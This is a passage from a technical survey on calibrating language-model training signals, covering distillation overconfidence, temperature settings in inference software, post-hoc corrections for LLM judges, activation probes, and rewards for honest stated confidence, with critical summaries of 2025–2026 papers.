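Suppose $z$ points to token A 60% of the time and to B 40% of the time, and the teacher assigns probability 0.99 to the token that $z$ points to. The student should give A about 0.60, but the formula gives an overconfident 0.71. With a teacher probability of 0.9999, it gives 0.86, although the student's evidence is the same. If $z$ pointed to each token half the time, the formula would correctly give 0.50.

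The third proposition is that developers choose demonstrations and solutions that help, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student would. A teacher that has read the solution can justifiably write "Confidence: 1.0" after its answer, but the student learns to write the same without having seen the solution.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked models to state their confidence after each answer, and trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on science questions and tool use. They then tried a remedy called CaOPD, in which the student answers each question several times and a checker computes its success rate. This rate replaces the stated confidence in both the student's answer and the teacher's prompt, and distillation continues as before. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B with demonstrations as the extra information. The gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage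 points, and ranking is the chance that a right answer has a strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| Task and training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, none | 31.0% | 0.897 | 58.7 | 0.587 | 0.307 |
| Science, distillation | 49.1% | 0.972 | 48.1 | 0.486 | 0.387 |
| Science, CaOPD | 50.0% | 0.382 | −11.8 | 0.266 | 0.599 |
| Tools, none | 64.7% | 0.971 | 32.4 | 0.324 | 0.396 |
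| Tools, distillation | 67.6% | 0.996 | 32.0 | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| Tools, CaOPD | 70.6% | 0.699 | −0.7 | 0.228 | 0.555 |

Zhang and colleagues write that distillation widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, but in their figures the gap narrowed in all eight comparisons because accuracy rose more than confidence. The harm is clearer on tool use, where confidence became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. After distillation, the model stated nearly the same confidence for every answer, so the right answer had strictly higher confidence than the wrong one in only 8.5% of pairs.

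CaOPD corrected much of this without lowering accuracy. On tool use, its gap was only −0.7 because overconfidence on some answers cancelled underconfidence on others, as the ECE of 0.228 shows. When the extra information was checker feedback, ECE on science questions fell only from 0.157 to 0.141. Eight answers per question were enough in the paper's tests, although an estimated success rate of 50% then has a standard error of 0.18.

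CaOPD corrects only the confidence that the model states. The student still learns the reasoning and the answer from the teacher, which has extra information, so the token probabilities in those parts can remain too high.

### Scaling the teacher's signal by its reliability

Even a teacher without extra information may score wrong answers above right ones. In *When and Where to Trust the Teacher*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 19 checkpoints from a distillation run and sampled eight answers to each of 150 prompts from every checkpoint. They scored each answer by its average log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the text is under the teacher than under the student. Among pairs with one right and one wrong answer to the same prompt, the wrong one scored higher 39% to 51% of the time, equivalent to a within-question AUROC of 0.49 to 0.61, hardly better than chance. Because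 the score measures relative likelihood, a correct solution in an unusual style can score badly.

One method adds the average log-ratio to a checker's reward before computing the group-relative advantage. Within each answer, it shifts credit between tokens according to $\delta_t$, weighted by $e^{-H_t/\tau_H}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the teacher's distribution at that token and $\tau_H$ sets how quickly the weight falls as entropy rises. The shifts sum to zero, so they don't change the total credit from the checker.

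With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the entropy-weighted method averaged 17.2% accuracy on five mathematics competitions, compared with 12.2% for plain distillation, 11.5% for GRPO and 16.3% for the best earlier combination. Removing the entropy weight reduced the average on three of the competitions from 25.6% to 21.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter student, the method beat the best earlier one by only 0.6 points.

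Entropy measures the teacher's confidence, so weighting by entropy works only where the teacher is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. If a calibrated teacher would give two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the weight with $\tau_H = 1$ is 0.54. An overconfident teacher that gives them 0.89 and 0.11 gets a weight of 0.71, so it has more influence.

*Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a token's probability with the teacher's entropy at the same point. The teacher's endorsement of token $v$ is

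$$s(v) = \min\big(1,\; \pi_T(v)\,e^{H}\big)$$

A token with a probability of 0.1 gets full endorsement if the teacher assigns equal probability to ten tokens. If the teacher assigns 0.9 to another token, the endorsement is only 0.14. The endorsement score therefore distinguishes uncertainty from firm disagreement, but the teacher can still be wrong when it firmly disagrees.

*Verify Before You Distill* (2026) argues that no function of the models' probabilities can by itself distinguish a right answer from an equally confident wrong one. Its method has the teacher answer each question a few times, checks the answers, and uses the teacher only on questions where the teacher's success rate reaches a threshold. The teacher's miscalibration cannot affect this decision, but it still affects the token rewards on the questions that pass.

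Other methods check whether the student's answers are correct. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) drops whole answers when the teacher's probability conflicts with the reward, such as a correct answer to which the teacher assigns a low probability. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) applies a similar rule to single tokens. It drops tokens in correct answers if they are less likely under the teacher than under the student, and tokens in wrong answers if they are more likely under the teacher. The rule removed 48% to 50% of tokens throughout training for one student and 40% to 44% for another, so the teacher's signal conflicted with the correctness check on nearly half of the tokens.

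If no checker is available but there are several specialist teachers, the developer can compare them with one another. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used three teachers, for mathematics, programming and following instructions, all trained from one shared model by reinforcement learning. The method measured how far each teacher's log probabilities had moved from the shared model's at each token. It then divided this distance by the teacher's own average, because the programming teacher had moved further than the mathematics teacher even on mathematics prompts (6.33 against 4.08). Teachers with a larger relative distance got more weight.

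Over five training runs, the student's average score was 30.0, compared with 24.9 before training and 30.5 for always using the right specialist. Sun and colleagues' method closed 91.5% of the gap between those two baselines, while equal weights closed 54.4%. On prompts that combined two skills, it closed 98.0%. The distance used to set the weights measures only how strongly reinforcement learning changed a teacher's preferences at that point, so a teacher that had become confidently wrong there would also get more weight.

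## Setting the temperature at which probabilities are computed

Every reward, soft label and weight described so far depends on the temperature at which the software computes it. Suppose a judge's logit for "yes" is 2 higher than its logit for "no", and the developer normalises over these two tokens. At temperature $T$, the probability of "yes" is then $\sigma(2/T)$. For the same judge and answer, this is practically 1 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.95 at 0.7, 0.88 at 1 and 0.69 at 2.5.

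### Sampling, scoring and calibration

The sampling temperature applies while a model generates text, so it affects which answers or reasoning the model produces. The scoring temperature applies when the software computes the probability of a verdict, a reference answer or a student's solution. The calibration temperature is the one that makes a model's probabilities best match its accuracy on labelled examples, such as the 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues found for their policy.

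One training run can use three different temperatures. The policy might sample its answers at 1, the judge might write its reasoning at 0.7, and the developer might score the judge's verdict at 2.5 because a calibration test gave that value. These are easy to confuse because inference software usually has a single setting called "temperature", which always controls sampling and in some configurations also changes the probabilities that the software returns. If the software has already applied 0.7 and the developer then applies 2.5, the effective temperature is 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75, and the probability of the verdict in the example becomes 0.76 instead of 0.69.

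Some methods require scoring and sampling to use the same temperature. If the two temperatures differ, VeriFree's reward, for example, is no longer the probability that the policy writes the reference answer.

With two options, changing the temperature doesn't change how answers rank by their probability of "yes", but it does change the differences between their rewards. For example, if the logit gaps between "yes" and "no" are 2 for one answer and 3 for another, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.95 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, both round to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the two answers get the same reward.

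With more than two options, changing the temperature can even change how answers rank by reward. Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 10. At a temperature of 1, it assigns one answer a probability of 0.6 for a score of 8 and 0.4 for a score of 3, and another answer 0.9 for a score of 6 and 0.1 for a score of 7. The probability-weighted scores are 6.0 and 6.1. At a temperature of 0.5 they are 6.5 and 6.0, so the first answer gets the higher reward.

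### Single tokens and whole answers

At a single position, temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, because it raises every probability to the same power and divides them all by the same total. Applying temperature to the probabilities of whole answers would also preserve their ranking. But as Mattei and Loureiro point out, the total would then be a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many to compute. Software therefore applies temperature to each token separately, which gives a different distribution over whole answers.

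Suppose a model starts its answer with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A, it writes C or D with equal probability. After B, it writes E (0.9) or F (0.1).

| Answer | Temperature 1 | Whole answers at 0.5 | Token by token at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| A, D | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| B, E | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| B, F | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

The most probable answer is B, E, and sharpening the distribution over whole answers makes it more probable. Sharpening token by token makes it only the third most probable, because the first step shifts probability towards A without accounting for the even split that follows.

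Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, derive the log probability of an answer at any temperature. In the notation used here, with $p_1$ for probabilities at a temperature of 1, it is

$$\log p_T(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\log p_1(y \mid x) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \sum_{v} p_1(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/T}$$

The first term alone would preserve the ranking of the answers. The second term depends on how spread out the distribution is at each position in the answer. At temperatures below 1, it favours answers that pass through uncertain positions, such as the even split after A.

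A developer who has stored the log probability of an answer therefore can't convert it to another temperature by dividing by $T$, and instead needs the whole next-token distribution at every position or a second scoring pass. Lower-temperature sampling also differs from the sharpening that confidence rewards cause, because sampling applies the temperature at each token, while the sharpening in the simplest case acts like a temperature on whole answers.

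Lowering the temperature can even make a model's answers more varied. Mattei and Loureiro give an example of a two-token answer in which the first token has two options, with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. The second token is almost certain after the less likely option, but has two nearly equally likely values after the other. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the model choose the likelier first token more often, which leaves the second token uncertain more often, and the entropy of the whole answer rises from 1.05 to 1.08. They have not shown how often this happens in real language models.

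### What the software returns

Developers often run open-weight models with vLLM or SGLang, two open-source inference programs. By default, vLLM computes log probabilities from the raw logits, before applying temperature and top-k or top-p truncation. (Top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.) A code change in vLLM added the option "processed_logprobs", which returns the final values after temperature and truncation, because reinforcement learning may need them. This contradicts two answers on vLLM's forum, in *How to get probs directly* and *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*, which say that vLLM has no built-in alternative to the raw values.

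Processed values are usually the wrong choice for a judge's verdict. If "yes" has a probability of 0.88 and top-p is 0.8, the software drops "no" and returns exactly 1 for "yes". Every answer for which "yes" has a probability of at least 0.8 then gets the same reward.

vLLM also accepts a list of up to 128 tokens for which it should return log probabilities. A developer can list "yes" and "no" and get both values even when one of them is very improbable, which avoids the ties that arise when software returns only the top 20 tokens.

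SGLang has two defaults that can mislead a developer. According to SGLang's *Sampling parameters*, it takes several default settings from a configuration file that comes with the model. If that file sets the temperature to 0.6 and the developer's request doesn't specify one, the model samples at 0.6. If the returned values include the temperature, the verdict of 0.88 would then become 0.97. SGLang also returns log probabilities only for the tokens it generates, unless the developer sets an earlier starting position. The developer needs that setting to score a reference answer or a student's solution, because that text is part of the input.

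SGLang may also apply temperature to the log probabilities of text it generates but not to those of text it only scores. Undated notes by a user, kenforever1, say that its log probabilities for generated tokens change with temperature. But Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had to modify SGLang to get temperature-scaled values for text it only scored, as described in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*. The notes are weak evidence, and either behaviour may have changed since.

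A quick test shows more reliably than documentation whether the reported log probabilities depend on the temperature. The developer sends the same prompt at temperatures of 1 and 0.5 and compares the log probabilities of two candidates for the first token. If they are −0.13 and −2.13 both times, the software computes them without the temperature. If the gap between them doubles from 2 to 4, the software applies the temperature first. Repeating the request with a low top-p shows whether truncation also affects the values.

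A developer can get log probabilities from any open-weight model, because they control the software that runs it. With a hosted model, the provider decides whether to return log probabilities and for how many tokens, and this may vary between its models. The developer should therefore run the test on the exact model version that will supply the rewards before building a method around its log probabilities.

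When software returns only a short list of tokens, the user must also decide whether to rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. Liu and colleagues trained students on the ten most probable tokens from each model and found that training became unstable without rescaling. The student could lower the loss by moving probability to tokens outside the list, where the loss did not count it.

### Agreement between trainer and sampler

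In reinforcement learning, one program usually samples the answers and another computes the updates. GRPO and PPO often make several updates on the same batch of answers. To account for changes in the policy since sampling, they multiply each token's advantage by a ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. They also stop rewarding increases in the token's probability once the ratio passes a limit, often 1.2. Both probabilities should be computed at the sampling temperature, as in Dang and colleagues' version of the objective.

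Suppose instead that the sampler reports probabilities at temperature 0.7 and the trainer computes them at temperature 1. With a logit gap of 2, the less likely token has a probability of 0.054 in the sampler and 0.119 in the trainer, so the ratio is already 2.2 before any training. The limit then removes this token's update if the answer is good, and the token's penalty is 2.2 times too strong if the answer is bad.

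The developer can catch the error by comparing the two programs' log probabilities for the same tokens before the first update. Small differences are normal, because sampling software often runs at lower numerical precision. Differences that are much larger for unlikely tokens suggest that the temperatures differ. The comparison has to use the sampler's own values, because some trainers recompute the old probabilities, so the ratio starts at 1 even when the temperature is wrong.

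Temperature also matters when training on soft labels. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) train models to draw random numbers from a requested distribution, using a soft-label loss that includes the sampling temperature. If a model trained with such a loss matches a label of 0.88 at a temperature of 0.7, its logit gap is 1.4. Sampling that model at a temperature of 1 gives a probability of only 0.80.

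### Experiments with the teacher's temperature

In distillation, the logit gap the student must learn depends on whether the temperature applies to the teacher alone or to both models. Suppose the teacher's logit gap is 2. If the software computes both models' probabilities at a temperature of 0.5, the student matches the teacher when its own gap is 2, just as it would at a temperature of 1. If the software applies 0.5 only to the teacher, the student must reach a gap of 4, which gives a probability of 0.98 at a temperature of 1.

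A low teacher temperature also makes the log-ratio rewards of on-policy distillation extreme. Suppose that at temperature 1 both models assign probability 0.1 to the token the student sampled and 0.9 to the only alternative. The reward is 0 because their distributions match, but it falls to −0.7 if the teacher's temperature is lowered to 0.75, and to −8.7 if it is lowered to 0.2.

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues compared three temperature settings with Qwen3-1.7B as the student. Training gave the best results on AIME 2024 when both models were at 1. Lowering only the teacher's temperature to 0.2 made training unstable, as the example would suggest. Setting both models to 0.8 also gave worse results, which they attribute partly to less varied text from the student. They conclude that 1 is the best setting, but they tried no value between 0.2 and 1 for the teacher alone. This student was also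 a difficult test case, because even its best runs improved at first and then declined.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a pilot that covers part of that gap. The teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained by reinforcement learning, and the student was the same model before that training. The student always sampled at temperature 1, and only the teacher's scoring temperature varied, over five values. A teacher temperature of 0.75 produced the best student. Cui and colleagues call this a working choice rather than an optimum, because they ran each setting only once and the run at 1.5 has results for only the first 20 of 100 rounds.

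Cui and colleagues also measured the teacher's average accuracy on three competition sets at different sampling temperatures. It was 41.4% at 0.5, 41.7% at 0.75 and 28.9% at 1. At 1, this teacher evidently gives too much probability to tokens that lead to wrong answers, so a student may well learn more from a sharper version of the distribution. But they tested every student at a temperature of 1. A student trained to match the teacher at 0.75 has already learned a sharper distribution, and the other students might have caught up if they had sampled at a lower temperature.

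In *Let the Data Decide*, Yuan, Li and Xu ran a much larger experiment in July 2026. Their 24-billion-parameter student learned from 100 billion tokens of existing text instead of its own answers. The soft labels came from the teacher's 256 most probable tokens, and the temperature applied only to the teacher. As the temperature approaches 0, the label becomes the teacher's most probable token. The table shows scores in percent. For MATH-500 and HumanEval, a programming test, the score is the share of problems solved within the stated number of attempts.

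| Test | Limit of 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 74.3 | 75.1 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 54.8 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 53.4 |
| MATH | 40.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| MATH-500, 128 attempts | 61.2 | 66.6 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| HumanEval, 1 attempt | 37.2 | 35.0 | 32.2 | 22.8 |
| HumanEval, 128 attempts | 89.6 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 90.2 |

No temperature is best on every test. Yuan and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag benefits from labels that include several plausible continuations, whereas DROP requires exact tokens. The large effect on HumanEval with one attempt probably comes partly from sampling. All the students sampled their answers at a temperature of 1, where a student with sharper probabilities writes fewer stray tokens. The difference disappears with 128 attempts.

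In a sample of their training text, the teacher gave its top token an average probability of 0.721 at a temperature of 1, and that token was the actual next token 71.6% of the time. The teacher was therefore close to calibrated on average at 1. Lower temperatures still produced better students on several tests, so the temperature that calibrates a teacher is not always the best one for training.

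These studies don't contradict one another. Liu and colleagues rejected a teacher temperature of 0.2, while Cui and colleagues' result is for 0.75. In both studies, the student wrote the text, so a token with a low teacher probability could incur a very large penalty. Yuan and colleagues' loss averages over the teacher's tokens, and its gradient with respect to each student logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which always lies between −1 and 1. This may be why their training worked even at the limiting temperature of 0.

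A developer can start with a teacher temperature of 1 and try one or two lower values, such as 0.75 and 0.5, with several runs each. Before comparing the students, the developer should find the best sampling temperature for each one. Otherwise, a teacher temperature may look better only because it has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature, which requires no retraining.

### Temperatures that change during training

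TAMPO, a method by Dang and colleagues, varies the sampling temperature during GRPO, choosing among ten values from 0.6 to 1.5. After each batch, it computes the probability that every answer would have had at each of the ten temperatures, without drawing new samples. An answer that includes some unlikely tokens is most probable at an intermediate temperature. In the earlier example, the answer B, E has a probability of 0.34 at a temperature of 2, 0.36 at 1 and 0.30 at 0.5, and this probability approaches zero as the temperature does.

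For each answer, TAMPO finds the temperatures that make that answer most probable. It raises their scores if the answer has a positive advantage and lowers them if the advantage is negative. It keeps a running average of these scores and draws the next sampling temperature from the values that score well. In the main run, the temperature was around 1.3 after the warm-up and gradually fell.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

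| Sampling temperature in training | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| 0.9 | 42.0% | 60.8% |
| 1.2 | 41.6% | 61.1% |
| 1.5 | 42.6% | 62.1% |
| Rising from 0.9 to 1.5 | 42.8% | 59.7% |
| TAMPO | 44.5% | 63.8% |

TAMPO's lead is small and depends on its settings. Its accuracy on one attempt was 41.6% with a slower running average and 40.9% when it always picked the top-scoring temperature. Neither was higher than the accuracy at any of the fixed temperatures tested. The comparison also leaves out a fixed temperature of 1, which TAMPO used during its warm-up.

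When a reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities at the sampling temperature, changing that temperature changes the reward even if the logits stay the same. For example, a token whose logit is 2 higher than that of its only alternative has a probability of 0.82 at a temperature of 1.3 and 0.90 at a temperature of 0.9, so the policy would seem to grow more confident as the temperature fell. The developer should therefore compute such rewards at one fixed temperature, and use the changing one only for sampling and for the ratio in the update.

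## Measuring miscalibration and correcting it before training

To measure a judge's miscalibration, a developer needs the judge's probabilities for a few hundred answers and the true label for each. The developer can then use the same labels to fit a correction, which takes seconds to compute and leaves the judge unchanged.

### Collecting and splitting the labels

The developer should sample the answers from the policy about to be trained, on questions from the training set, because a judge can be calibrated on one kind of answer and overconfident on another. The developer then runs the judge on these answers with the same prompt, model version and software settings as in training. Four answers to each of 200 questions give 800 labels, which the developer can also use to measure how well the judge separates right from wrong answers to the same question.

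Those 800 labels carry less information than 800 independent ones. If outcomes on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, four answers carry as much information as $4/(1 + 3 \times 0.5) = 1.6$ independent ones, and the whole set as much as about 320. The developer should also put all the answers to a question in the same half of the data, because they tend to have similar scores and outcomes. If they were split, a correction fitted to some of them would look better on the rest than it would on new questions.

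Errors in the labels carry over into the correction. Suppose a judge is calibrated, so that 90% of the answers to which it gives 0.90 are right. If an automatic checker rejects a fifth of the right answers, the measured accuracy is 72%, and correcting the judge to match makes it underconfident. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) found that grading answers by pattern matching understated the accuracy of 13 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on open-ended mathematics by 5 to 30 percentage points. A large model that saw the reference answer did much better, agreeing with 97.5% of 3,212 human annotations. A developer with reference answers can have such a model label most of the data and have people check a sample.

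The developer draws a reliability diagram with about ten bins and fits a correction on the first half of the questions, then compares the Brier score and log loss with and without the correction on the second half. ECE is a poor test on small samples because chance alone raises it. A perfectly calibrated judge that gives 60 verdicts a probability of 0.75 and 40 verdicts a probability of 0.55 would have an average ECE of about 0.05 across samples of this size.

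### Four corrections

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number, which the developer chooses to minimise the log loss on the labelled answers:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

A temperature of 2.5 changes the probabilities on the judge's 100 verdicts from 0.95 and 0.60 to 0.76 and 0.54, close to the actual accuracies of 0.75 and 0.55. ECE falls from 0.14 to about 0.01, the Brier score from 0.2365 to 0.2117, and the log loss from 0.750 to 0.613. Fitting the temperature to these verdicts gives 2.7, which is hardly better.

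A temperature can't move a probability of 0.5, so it can't repair a judge that leans towards "yes". Suppose the judge gives "yes" 0.90 on half the answers and 0.10 on the other half, and 70% of the first group and 10% of the second are right. The best temperature produces 0.80 and 0.20, which are both wrong by 0.10. Platt scaling adds a shift:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

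With $a = 0.69$ and $b = -0.68$, it gives the correct 0.70 and 0.10. To find a shift like this, the developer has to fit the probability of "yes" against whether the answer is right, because fitting the probability of the judge's verdict against whether the verdict is right would mix the two groups.

Beta calibration uses separate slopes for the two ends of the scale:

$$q = \sigma\big(a \log p + b \log(1-p) + c\big)$$

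The value of $b$ controls the correction near 1 and $a$ controls it near 0. With $a = 1$, $b = -0.4$ and $c = 0$, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86, while 0.01 stays at 0.01. These values suit a judge that is overconfident when it approves answers but reliable when it rejects them. Setting $b = -a$ gives Platt scaling. The correction preserves the order of the scores as long as $a$ is positive and $b$ is negative, which the developer should check after fitting.

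Isotonic regression assumes no formula. It finds the non-decreasing function $g$ that minimises the squared error:

$$\min_{g \text{ non-decreasing}} \; \sum_i \big(g(p_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

Wherever accuracy falls as the score rises, the algorithm merges the neighbouring groups and assigns them their average accuracy. If equal numbers of verdicts at scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have accuracies of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the corrected scores are 0.6, 0.75 and 0.75. This can correct any miscalibration in which accuracy never falls as the score rises, but it may give the same reward to two answers that the judge scored differently.

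Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive $a$, and beta calibration with parameters of the right sign preserve the order of the scores, so they leave AUROC unchanged (0.61 in the example). Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly by creating ties, but it never reverses the order of two answers. If a judge prefers the wrong answer to a question, none of the four methods will reverse that preference.

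A single correction, like a single value of $\beta$, can't fix a judge that is calibrated on medicine but overconfident on law. The developer can fit a separate correction for each field, or add the field to Platt scaling as an extra term.

### How many labels to collect

The 100 verdicts are too few to estimate even a single parameter, the temperature, precisely. Its standard error gives a range of about 2.1 to 3.6, so a raw probability of 0.95 could be corrected to anything from 0.69 to 0.80. With 400 verdicts, that range narrows to 0.72 to 0.78. Isotonic regression estimates the accuracy of each step separately, and getting the standard error down to 0.05 takes up to 100 labels per step.

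These calculations suggest using about 200 independent labels for temperature scaling, 400 for Platt scaling, somewhat more for beta calibration, and 1,000 or more for isotonic regression. The test half also needs several hundred labels. In the example, the correction improves the Brier score by 0.025, but with only 100 test verdicts the standard error of that improvement is 0.013.

With too few labels, isotonic regression tends to produce extreme probabilities. If the true accuracy at the top of the scale is 75%, there is a 24% chance that the five highest-scored verdicts are all correct, in which case the corrected probability in that range is exactly 1. A single later wrong verdict in that range then makes the log loss infinite, so developers usually limit the output to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99.

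*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) suggests that far fewer labels are enough. Li combined the votes of 38 to 174 judges on each of four benchmarks into one probability per pair of answers, then fitted corrections on half of the pairs and tested them on the other half. On JudgeBench, whose pairs have objectively right answers, the log loss was 1.219 without correction, 0.545 with temperature scaling, 0.012 with Platt scaling, and 0.016 with beta calibration using a penalty that keeps its parameters near the values that leave probabilities unchanged. Beta calibration needed only about 30 labels. Isotonic regression had a log loss of 0.001, but Li considers this overfitting because it gave every pair the same probability.

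The result for isotonic regression casts doubt on the whole comparison. A constant prediction can have a log loss of 0.001 on held-out pairs only if nearly all of them have the same label. One exception among the 175 test pairs from JudgeBench would raise the loss to 0.04. Beta calibration also raised accuracy from 74% to about 100%, using only a single score that had been wrong on a quarter of the pairs. The most likely explanation is that the better answer was always coded as 1, so the corrections learned to predict 1 regardless of the judges' scores. If so, the experiment doesn't show that isotonic regression overfits or that 30 labels are enough, and it can't support Li's main claim that keeping weak judges works better than selecting the best ones.

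Li's theoretical argument for keeping weak judges doesn't depend on these data. If the judges err independently and the developer knows how often each is right, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each by $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is the judge's accuracy. A judge that is right 30% of the time gets a weight of −0.85 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so they are equally useful. Combining judges this way can improve the ranking of answers, which correcting a single score can't do.

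### Judges trained to match human disagreement

On questions of taste, a judge should predict the share of people who prefer an answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state that share. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 5,000 pairs of answers with ten labels each, and the target was the share of labels that favoured answer B. For reinforcement learning, they used the same total number of labels but spread them over 50,000 pairs, with one label each. The reward was $1 - (p-y)^2$, where $p$ was the probability the judge stated and $y$ was the pair's label.

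One label per pair is enough because the reward is right on average. If a share $s$ of people prefer B, the expected reward is

$$1 - (p - s)^2 - s(1-s)$$

which is highest at $p = s$. The judge never sees $s$, but over many similar pairs it gains most by stating it.

The table compares the trained judges with the token probabilities of the original models, before and after temperature scaling.

| Source of the probability | Gemma-2-9B, ECE | Gemma-2-9B, Brier | Qwen-2.5-7B, ECE | Qwen-2.5-7B, Brier |
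|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Token probability with fitted temperature | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Stated, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| Stated, after reinforcement learning | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.110 |

For Gemma, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, gave a lower ECE than either kind of training. Reinforcement learning had the better Brier score because it also improved the verdicts. Agreement with the majority rose from 81% to 87%, and the share of pairs whose verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped rose from 80% to 89%. Temperature scaling changed neither figure. Two corrections that need no labels helped little. One of them, which divides by the judge's probabilities for an empty prompt, raised Gemma's ECE to 0.160.

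The comparison between the two kinds of training is confounded because reinforcement learning also used ten times as many different pairs. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the judges learned from a model's simulation of human disagreement. On PandaLM, a test with three human annotators per pair, the Gemma judge trained by reinforcement learning agreed with the human majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This agreement rate measures the judge's verdicts and gives little information about its probabilities. The training also applies only to the number the judge writes, and Li and colleagues did not test whether it improved the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B".

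### Probes on the judge's activations

For a judge that reasons before its verdict, the token probabilities may contain too little information to be worth correcting. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) measured how well several signals separated right from wrong verdicts on JudgeBench. With Qwen 32B as the judge, token probability had an AUROC of 0.51, both before and after temperature scaling. An accurate correction of such a score gives almost every verdict the same value, the judge's average accuracy, which is useless as a reward.

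Radharapu and colleagues instead took the signal from inside the network, using a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. They recorded the activations at the last token of the judge's output and fitted the probe to predict whether the verdict was right, using the Brier score as the loss. Activations from a middle layer worked best. They divided the labelled data, about 12,700 pairs with objectively right answers and 10,200 with human preferences, between training and testing.

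These are the ECEs for two judges. Majority confidence is the share of ten sampled verdicts that agree.

| Test set | Judge | Stated confidence | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective pairs, as in training | Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Objective pairs, as in training | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
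| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| RewardBench | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe needs only one run of the judge, so it uses about a tenth of the compute of a vote over ten samples. It was underconfident on RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, because it had been trained on harder pairs. A developer whose policy improves during training could have the same problem.

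The probe was trained on thousands of labels and the other two signals used none, so part of its lead in ECE may come from the labels. A fairer comparison would have applied Platt scaling, fitted to the same data, to the stated confidence. AUROC is a better measure here because Platt scaling wouldn't change it. The probe's AUROC was only slightly higher than that of stated confidence, at 0.71 compared with 0.69 for Qwen 32B and 0.581 compared with 0.580 for Llama 70B.

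A probe's output replaces the token probability rather than correcting it. The developer can use the output as the reward when the judge's verdict is "right" and one minus the output when the verdict is "wrong". The probe requires access to the judge's activations, which rules out most hosted models, and the developer probably needs a new probe whenever the judge changes.

### Rewards that pay for honest confidence

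A developer can also train a model to state calibrated confidence while it learns to answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The policy writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $q$. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

If the answer is right with probability $p$ and the policy states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The second term is zero when $q = p$, and $p^2$ is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the policy maximizes its expected reward by giving that answer and stating its true probability. For example, when $q = p$, the expected reward is 0.36 for an answer that is right 60% of the time and 0.16 for one that is right 40% of the time.

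Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several passages. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a plain reward of 0 or 1, and the ECE of the stated confidence was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46, so the calibration carried over only partly. The policy also wrote 249 tokens per answer instead of 92, because its output included an analysis of its uncertainty. Without that analysis, it wrote 113 tokens per answer, and ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09.

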